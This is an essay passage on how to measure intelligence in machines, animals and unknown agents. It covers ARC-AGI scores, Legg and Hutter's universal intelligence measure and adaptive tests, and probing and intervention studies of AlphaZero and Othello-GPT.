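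A tester could help settle the matter by giving the colours in a puzzle different numbers, which would change its appearance but none of its rules. A model that had learned to reason about shapes should do about as well as before, whereas one that depended on familiar patterns should do worse, like the agents in the Animal-AI arena that failed when the walls changed colour. The Winograd pairs provide the opposite check, since a tiny change in wording should change the answer. A system needs to pass both checks, because it could pass the first by ignoring every change and might pass the second by reacting to every change.

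A high cost per puzzle can reveal that a system relies on brute force. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of more than a thousand. o3 needed an enormous amount of computing to gain its last 12 points, which suggests that it searched a great deal. The 2026 contest entries can't have worked that way. One of them, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with four graphics cards in twelve hours, without internet access.

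An answer that costs little to produce may depend on expensive training, which Chollet's formula counts as experience. Some puzzles can also be solved by an inexpensive search. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The program uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide a search for short programs that fit the examples. A score of 13% is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to learn.

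Errors can be more informative than the total score, as the 28 failed Winograd pairs were. Wasted actions are similarly informative in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who is guessing will need many of them. The foundation checked that a million steps of random play could not complete any level after the first. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed it writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer, but a player that used so few actions must have had a good idea of how the game worked.

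By these criteria, the ARC-AGI-3 result is much better evidence of a real ability than the Winograd result was. The machines had no solved levels to copy, and they learned from very few actions. Practice on similar games may still have helped. Frieder's system kept its weights fixed during each game and learned by writing confirmed and rejected rules to files. However, one of the selected entries used weights from earlier reinforcement learning.

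The ability may also be narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that tests like ARC risk measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Sol's results support this, since it could prove an open conjecture but scored 7.8%. High scores should therefore also be treated with caution as evidence of what a system can do elsewhere.

### Correcting a test or moving the goalposts

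Whenever machines pass a test, someone proposes a harder one, and it can look as if no result would ever be good enough. The ARC Prize Foundation openly makes new versions of its test as AI improves, because it wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. It designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the 2025 contest. A very low score at launch therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks. It is evidence that they found something machines did badly, but it doesn't measure how far behind machines are in general.

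Levesque and colleagues had claimed that doing better than guessing would require working out what was going on in the sentence. Two of them later withdrew that claim, and their correction is more convincing because the flaw can be demonstrated without pointing to the machine that passed. A model can beat chance with the nouns removed, which shows that the sentences were flawed. Without this evidence, the withdrawal could have looked like an excuse. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that if they had required explanations as well as answers, they would probably have ended up writing about how hard explanations are to mark.

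ARC's record is more mixed. The foundation set the 85% threshold in advance and paid the prize when teams passed it. It was already building ARC-AGI-3 when the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 had scored 24%, so the new version was not a reaction to the 2026 winners. It also still credits the first version with detecting the arrival of reasoning models. But it had presented both earlier versions as resistant to memorisation, and blamed training on similar puzzles only after scores had risen. That explanation is plausible, but a line from one model's reasoning does not test it directly, as the relabelling experiment would.

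The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. No set of grid games could establish that, so a system could beat ARC-AGI-3 and still not be AGI. Saying so would be changing the standard only if the foundation had promised that beating the test would count as AGI.

Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. In April 2026 the foundation wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the foundation says the proof drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. If machines at first score near zero on ARC-AGI-4, its designers will have to explain what kind of invention the test requires that the proof did not.

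## Measuring an agent about which nothing is assumed

ARC's puzzles suit solvers that can see a coloured grid, know what an object is and want to win. Animal experiments need a subject that moves and gets hungry. Suppose an agent shares no language with us, has no body we would recognise, and wants nothing we know how to give it. It might be a program found running on a server, a colony of some organism or the source of a radio signal. How would its intelligence show?

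### A sum over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed it as a formula. Because they could not assume that a machine would understand instructions, they borrowed animal psychologists' method of giving rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads.

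The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the same history.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
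- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- **Υ(π)**, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's definition counts only the reward an agent earns, while Chollet's takes account of what the agent already knew. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and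 gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry the most weight.

The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. A learner that also remembers its previous action scores higher again, since it can cope with an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". Planning also raises the score. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, whereas climbing brings none until the agent slides down, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs.

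AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent, which no computer could run, that considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score close to people, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

A giant lookup table like Block's could also get a high score. Legg and Hutter accept this, because they want machines that work well and "simply do not care" how the machines do it. They answer Searle the same way. If understanding improves performance, the measure will reflect it, and otherwise it is irrelevant to their purpose. This position is consistent, but it means that we can't tell from a high Υ how an agent gets its results.

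Another objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Those theorems assume that every problem counts equally, so they do not apply to a measure that gives simple environments more weight, although the ranking of agents then depends heavily on the weights.

### The same agents in a different notation

Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

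| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2 bits) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second (3 bits) | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Third (5 bits) | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **0.28** |

Agent B scores slightly higher. In another programming language, the first environment's description might need only 1 bit while the other two stay as long as before. The first environment's weight then rises to 0.5, so A scores 0.50 and B about 0.41. A now counts as more intelligent, although neither the agents nor the environments have changed.

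Changing the reference machine has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so the change can lengthen a description by at most the length of the translator. For an object that takes a billion bits to describe, a translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters. But the environments with the most weight have very short descriptions, so a translator of that length can matter a lot. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight.

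Someone could even rig the result by altering an ordinary reference machine so that the single bit 0 means "chess" and every other program begins with a 1. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and all the other environments together would have less than that. If Deep Blue collected all the reward available in chess, it would outrank every agent that always lost at chess, however good that agent was at everything else.

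Legg and Hutter reply that we can insist on a simple reference machine, which would rule out one with chess built in. They expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they found that natural choices hardly affected the ranking of their simple learners. They admit that nobody has found an elegant way to identify a single simplest machine.

These replies work best when one agent is better in almost every environment. If B did at least as well as A in every environment, no choice of weights could put A ahead. The replies work less well for agents that are good at different things, as machines usually are.

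Bill Hibbard suggested leaving out all environments below some minimum complexity. In the toy case, leaving out the first environment makes B the winner in both languages, but A then scores zero, the same as an agent that can do nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe raise the same objection, that the easy environments are the ones you need for assessing weak subjects. They add that it isn't clear where to set the minimum, and that agents need longer to show what they can do in complex environments.

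*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions made in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe, so it takes a further argument to show that success in a simple environment should count for more. Legg and Hutter argue that the weighting rewards agents, on average, for following the razor, but this gives someone who doubts the razor no reason to accept the weights.

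### Tests that adjust themselves

Nobody can calculate Υ, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, there are infinitely many environments, and the agent may stay in each one forever. Legg and Hutter defined the measure and left the test for later. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to develop one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that this was not straightforward.

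Hernández-Orallo had already built a simpler test, the C-test, in which the test-taker gives the next letter in a sequence. Psychologists usually measure a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, but he calculated it from a version of Kolmogorov complexity that includes running time and is therefore computable. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves two simpler sequences. People's scores on the C-test correlated closely with their scores on an IQ test. Then Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that such questions capture only part of intelligence at best.

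Their next proposal was an *anytime test*, which a tester can stop at any moment and still get a score. It works as follows:

1. Set the complexity to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Pick an environment of about that complexity that the agent has not met before.
3. Let the agent act until time runs out, and record its average reward, which can be anything from −1 to 1.
4. Raise the complexity if the reward was positive and lower it if the reward was negative, in proportion to the reward.
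5. Lengthen the time limit by half and return to step 2.

The score is the average of the rewards so far. At a complexity of 4, a reward of 0.5 raises the complexity to 5, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 3. The change is proportional to the reward so that an agent can't game the test. If any failure sent the agent back a whole level, it could score nearly 1 on an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 on the next, and collect easy points indefinitely.

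The environments also have to be fair. An agent that acts at random must average zero reward, or a fast but stupid agent could score well just because rewards are easy to get. The agent's actions must also always be able to affect its later rewards, because an environment that gives every agent the same rewards can't be used to compare them. In one example, the agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid with two objects, Good and Evil, that each follow a repeating path. Without being told how the environment works, it gains reward for being close to Good and loses reward for being close to Evil. An agent in the same cell as Good, with Evil three cells away, gets 1 − ¼ = 0.75.

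The time limit starts at a microsecond and grows quickly, reaching about one second in the 35th round. The first 34 rounds take less than two seconds altogether. A person would hardly have moved by then, so they would score zero in those rounds, and the zeros would count toward their average. If they then earned 0.5 in every round up to the 50th, about 21 minutes into the test, they would score 0.16. A machine that played equally well but was fast enough to start in the first round would score 0.5.

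Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider speed a legitimate part of the result, though it matters less the longer the test lasts. They also describe a version that limits the number of moves instead of the time. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the move-limited one is slow but intelligent.

Researchers tested a prototype, without the automatic adjustment, on people and on Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey, calls the prototype a first effort towards a universal test. People did not clearly do better than Q-learning. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) list possible reasons, including that the patterns were too simple and that no task involved other agents. They conclude that the prototype could be given to any subject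 but did not measure intelligence properly.

They could tell something was wrong because everybody already agreed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. For an unknown agent, there is no such agreement to check the score against. Testers therefore have to establish that a universal test can be trusted on familiar subjects first, then hope it works equally well on unfamiliar ones. The survey describes a field called *universal psychometrics*, which aims to measure the cognitive abilities of any system, whether a person, an animal, a machine, a group or some mixture of these.

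### When the subject has no way to answer

Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Researchers found that another patient, Scott Routley, could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things while a scanner recorded his brain activity. Before those discoveries, neither patient could have scored above zero on any ordinary intelligence test, because they had no way to communicate their answers.

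Dowe and Hernández-Orallo deal with this by separating the task from the *interface*, which is how the subject receives the task and responds. The task must be the same for every subject, but the interface should suit the subject, without giving away part of the answer or hiding part of the question. For example, the exercises in the prototype can appear as a string of characters or as a picture. Both contain the same information, but people would normally do much better with the picture. Timing is also part of the interface. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, can take in the positions of nine numerals in 60 milliseconds, which is too short for most people. A plant would need a far slower test than any animal.

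A subject's universal score is then the best score it would get through any interface. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is the higher of its two scores, provided that the better setup gave it no information about the games. A low score is never final, because nobody can try every interface and an untried one might reveal an ability that the others missed.

Scores can also come out too high. The best score from many short trials may be partly luck, which could be a problem in CheeseBench. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's definition avoids this by assuming unlimited testing time. A real tester could instead retest the best-scoring interface on new tasks. A long search for the right interface may also train the subject, so that the test partly measures what the subject could become. Resetting the subject between trials would prevent this, but a tester can do that only with a program,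 not with an ape.

Testing gets harder as the tester knows less about the subject. In an ordinary exam, the examiner knows who the subject is, what motivates them, how to communicate with them and how fast to go. With a strange animal, the tester may know only that it is there. Legg and Hutter's measure is of little use here because it depends on the agent trying to get the reward. An agent that doesn't want the reward might score no better than one acting at random. The tester first has to find out what the agent wants by watching its habits and what it resists, as children do with insects.

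### Gears, numbers and beaver dams

In the hardest case, the tester has only an object or a signal and doesn't know whether there is an agent at all. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest checking how far a signal can be compressed. A pulsar's regular beat can be compressed to a very short description, while random noise can't be compressed. A message should fall between the two, with later parts that build on earlier ones.

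In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming machine, with superconducting cables carrying large currents and dozens of gears turning in perfect mesh. He thought you could recognise it as the product of an intelligence without knowing what it was for, because very different goals lead to the same smaller problems, and you can recognise the solutions to those. Parts have to last, so hard metal is useful. Force produced in one place has to reach another, and gears can carry it there, whereas most randomly shaped parts would jam or fly off.

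The argument does assume that the makers' goals are fairly stable. If those goals changed at random from moment to moment, the makers would have no use for durable parts, and their behaviour would look like noise.

It may also detect too much. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes an optimisation process as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and counts both natural selection and human intelligence as examples. The discussion thread *Seq Rerun Recognizing Intelligence* compares the machine to a beehive or a beaver dam. If alien "bees" build such machines by instinct, the machines should all be much alike. Comparing them would be a useful check, but it requires more than one machine.

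In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) answers a similar objection about coral reefs, which are larger than the pyramids, by saying that intelligence solves problems faster than evolution does. Evolution took about a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. So the best evidence of intelligence would be a record of how quickly the designs changed after a new problem arose, which a single object can't provide.

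Minsky argues that we could talk to aliens, because minds that face the same limits on space, time and materials will come up with some of the same ideas. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once began working through all possible Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. All the rest counted, by making a string of symbols one longer over and over.

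He concluded that any mind searching through simple processes will soon find arithmetic, and that nothing else nearby resembles it. If you try to invent a number system without 4, then 2 + 2 has to be 5, which makes 5, 7 and 9 even. Once you have repaired everything else, you have only renamed the old numbers.

Others had reached the same conclusion as Minsky by a different route. CosmicOS (2014), a project for composing messages to aliens, traces the idea to the scientist Lancelot Hogben, who expected any beings who organise their lives around the seasons to have a concept of number. Hogben's agreement with Minsky is encouraging, but both were human and may have shared assumptions that other minds would not.

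Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and says they may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution. His experiment also shares the weakness of Legg and Hutter's measure. Counting machines are among the simplest in Turing's notation, but other machines could be simpler in a different notation.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studies what simple programs can do, accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. In *A New Kind of Science*, he points out that prime numbers are a poor sign of intelligence because a vast range of systems can generate them with no apparent need for it. In *Showing Off to the Universe* (2018), he considers what humanity might leave behind to impress later visitors, and rejects elaborate patterns because many physical systems produce equally elaborate ones. He argues that sending scientific data does not solve the problem either, because the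 more directly a signal represents its subject, the more easily an ordinary physical process could have made it, and the more interpretation it involves, the harder it is for a stranger to recognise.

Archaeologists have this trouble even with things humans made. Many prehistoric structures line up with the sun or the landscape, but Wolfram notes that it is almost never clear whether the builders intended this. His other example, the Antikythera device from about 100 BC, supports Yudkowsky's argument more than his own. Its purpose was very difficult to work out, but people could tell from its bronze gears that someone had made it.

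If Minsky and Wolfram are both right, a list of primes from space is weak evidence of a mind, because something without a mind could also produce it. A machine's "yes" is weak evidence of a trait for the same reason if systems without the trait would also answer "yes". Sending primes would still be a sensible way to begin a conversation.

A reply would be much better evidence. Suppose we answered the primes with a list that contained a mistake, and the source sent it back corrected. Few natural processes would respond to the mistake. But a simple error-checking program could correct it, so we would need other kinds of problems, and would have to decide which to set and how much each should count.

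## Studying the inside of game-playing networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but it can reply only with chess moves. To learn how it chooses them, researchers have to watch it play or examine its neural network.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations before the program moves. AlphaZero learned without human games, starting with random moves and improving by playing against itself. This makes it a useful subject, because any human concept inside it must have come from playing chess, whereas a language model may describe its thinking in human terms simply by imitating people.

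### Reading a concept from the activations

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was one of the team. Their tool was the linear probe, a simple formula that tries to read a concept from the activations at one layer of the network:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

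The z's are the activations for one position. Each of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, so n is 16,384. The w's and b are numbers that the researchers adjust until g(z) is as close as possible to the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the player is in check, a further step turns the sum into a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

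The true values came from ordinary code. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, contains functions written by people that score such things as king safety and how freely the pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues used these functions and programmed 116 more concepts themselves. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

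r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error ÷ the squared error from always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing, so it needs controls:

- **The raw input.** A probe can count the pieces from a plain description of the board, so a good score for piece count says nothing about the network.
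- **An untrained network.** Random weights still mix the input into thousands of new combinations, and some of them may help the probe by luck.
- **Random labels.** With 16,384 weights to adjust, a probe can fit a lot of noise. If it can also predict meaningless numbers for new positions, something is wrong with the test. In this study, it could not.

The probe also has to be simple, or it might compute the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore penalised large weights, which forced each probe to use only a small share of the activations.

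A rising score means that the network has rearranged the information about the position into a form that a simple sum can pick out. The network can't add any information about the position, because all of it is already in the input, but it can make that information easier to read. An encrypted photograph, similarly, contains the same information as the original but is harder to read.

### What AlphaZero learned and when

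Many human concepts could be read from the network's activations. In a longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, from the tenth layer on and after 64,000 of the million training steps. For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off around the tenth. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, never became readable, possibly because pawns are spread over the board and the penalty favours probes that use few activations.

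The researchers also tried to predict the network's forecast of a game's result from a few human concepts, to see which concepts were associated with a favorable or unfavorable forecast at each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the total worth of the pieces) and space begin to predict the forecast |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of what it will know about material |
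| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves replace a nearly even spread |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, mobility and threats gain real weight |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces come close to those in chess manuals |

Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen any of the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps misjudged the value of pieces in complicated exchanges. It lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. The next improvement he noticed was in king safety. His account matches the table, which makes both more believable, because an expert watching games and a formula fitted to activations are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

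Human beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before they learn about king safety. But AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those in human chess. Most of the earliest recorded games open with the king's pawn, and players tried a wider range of first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, since the historical records come from fairly expert players and AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

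AlphaZero also developed differently from one training run to the next and ended up with different preferences. Black has two main replies to an opening called the Ruy Lopez, and many experts consider them equally good. One run gave the first reply a probability of 93%, and another gave it 5.5%.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

A probe can find a concept only if somebody has already defined it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked.

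They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, like the weights in a probe. With no human labels to fit, they used AlphaZero's search. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and an inferior line that it had also explored, then looked for a v that made the weighted sum of activations higher along the better line:

v · z(chosen line) > v · z(inferior line), at every step.

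The chosen plan has more of whatever v measures than the alternatives do. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They kept as many of the weights as possible at zero to remove anything irrelevant. They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because a concept that separates the two versions probably came late in training.

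This produced a great many candidates, including some that applied to only one position. Two filters reduced the number:

1. **Can another program learn it?** The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. It trained on some of the examples and then tried the rest. As a control, another copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved less. Filtering at this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
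2. **Is it new to people?** The researchers checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both.

The researchers then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on three or four concepts each. The players tried to solve four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

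| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the extra move was not wasted. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces and had the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

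All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too low, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for these results when changes are counted in whole puzzles. The gain would still be unlikely to be luck alone, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

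The test with people also lacked the control used for the student program, since no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions instead of the chosen ones. The players may have just learned to expect strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it is less likely with top players because they look for unobvious ideas all the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The study is good evidence that the grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

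If they did learn the concepts, they had no verbal explanation from the machine and almost none from the researchers, who could describe the concepts only roughly. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

### Reading is not using

Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, that are both 1 when the player is in check and 0 otherwise, but only a affects the choice of move. A probe attached to b will detect check perfectly, even though the network doesn't use b. You can discover this by changing the activations by hand. When the player is in check, setting a to 0 may change the move, but setting b to 0 won't. Studying more positions won't reveal the difference, because a and b are always equal.

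McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation, and explain why intervening is awkward in chess. Changing the board to alter one concept can alter others too. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations instead might put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output might then be nonsense.

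In an earlier version of their study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) amplified a concept inside AlphaZero's network, and its moves changed. The clearest example of this kind of intervention, however, comes from a simpler game and a network that was not trained to win.

### A board inside a network that never received one

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of your own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so you can't read a disc's current colour directly from a list of moves.

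Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move, using nothing but lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on the board except the four in the centre, which are full at the start of the game. The researchers did not give it the rules or a board, or tell it which squares were neighbours.

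After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It might have memorised the games, so Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the new copy's predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time.

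They then used probes to find out whether the activations contained the state of the board. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe hardly did better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, was right almost every time on the trained network but did not do well on the untrained one. This suggests that it relied on information in the trained network, since a probe powerful enough to compute the board on its own should have done well on both.

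Next came the intervention. Suppose Black is to move and three squares in a row contain a black disc, a white disc and nothing. Black can play on the empty square, because that would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap, and the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in some other direction. Li and colleagues made this sort of change inside the network:

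1. They picked one disc and left the list of moves alone.
2. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the opposite colour for that disc.
3. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the original board from the earlier moves.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

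The predictions changed to fit the altered board, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes as confirmation that the representation has a causal role. The result is convincing because the rules of Othello determined in advance which moves should appear and disappear, whereas almost any interference might have changed the predicted moves somehow.

The linear probe had failed because it used the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network does represent the board linearly, but as "mine", "yours" and "empty" rather than by color. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and no fixed set of weights can translate it into "black" for both. With the right labels, simple vector arithmetic on the activations was enough to control the model's moves.

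So when a probe fails, the researcher may have tested for the wrong concept. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a chess network of grandmaster strength. They could detect them with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", which may be right, but Othello-GPT's board would also have looked alien to anyone who had probed only for black and white pieces. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar drop for threats in AlphaZero and left open whether the later layers had discarded the information or stored it in a more complicated form.

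Othello-GPT was one small model, but the finding has held up in others. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Does the network look ahead?

McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's network looks ahead a little, although a chess network could play well just by recognising familiar kinds of position and leaving the search procedure to consider what happens next. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. Another probe predicted Stockfish's overall score. Its largest errors included 12 cases where it rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White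 could take Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula leaves such captures to its search, whereas the activations apparently already reflected them.

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues published evidence of look-ahead in a chess network running without search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends their analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. Other researchers have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and have shown that the parts of the networks responsible for planning affect their moves.

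Finding the part of a network that looks ahead is not enough to predict what the network will play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned priors, its built-up expectations about which moves are likely to be right, can override its look-ahead, so a network that is able to find a move may still play a different one. In those positions, someone who had correctly identified the look-ahead mechanism, and intervened to prove that it mattered, would still make wrong predictions. Testing only the network's play would wrongly suggest that it had no look-ahead at all.

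### A chip that everyone already understood

All these studies depend on methods that might give convincing results without explaining anything. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods of neuroscience have this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, as if it were a brain. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs a small operation such as adding two numbers, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. A good method should have led to a similar description.

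Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip and could record all 3,510 of its transistors at once while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, advantages that no neuroscientist has.

First they removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only some of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game may need and another may not, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

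Next they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found some with a strong relationship, though none of those they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also reduced the whole chip's activity to six underlying patterns, some of which closely tracked real signals, including the chip's clock. This resembles a successful probe, but finding these signals did not reveal how the chip processes information.

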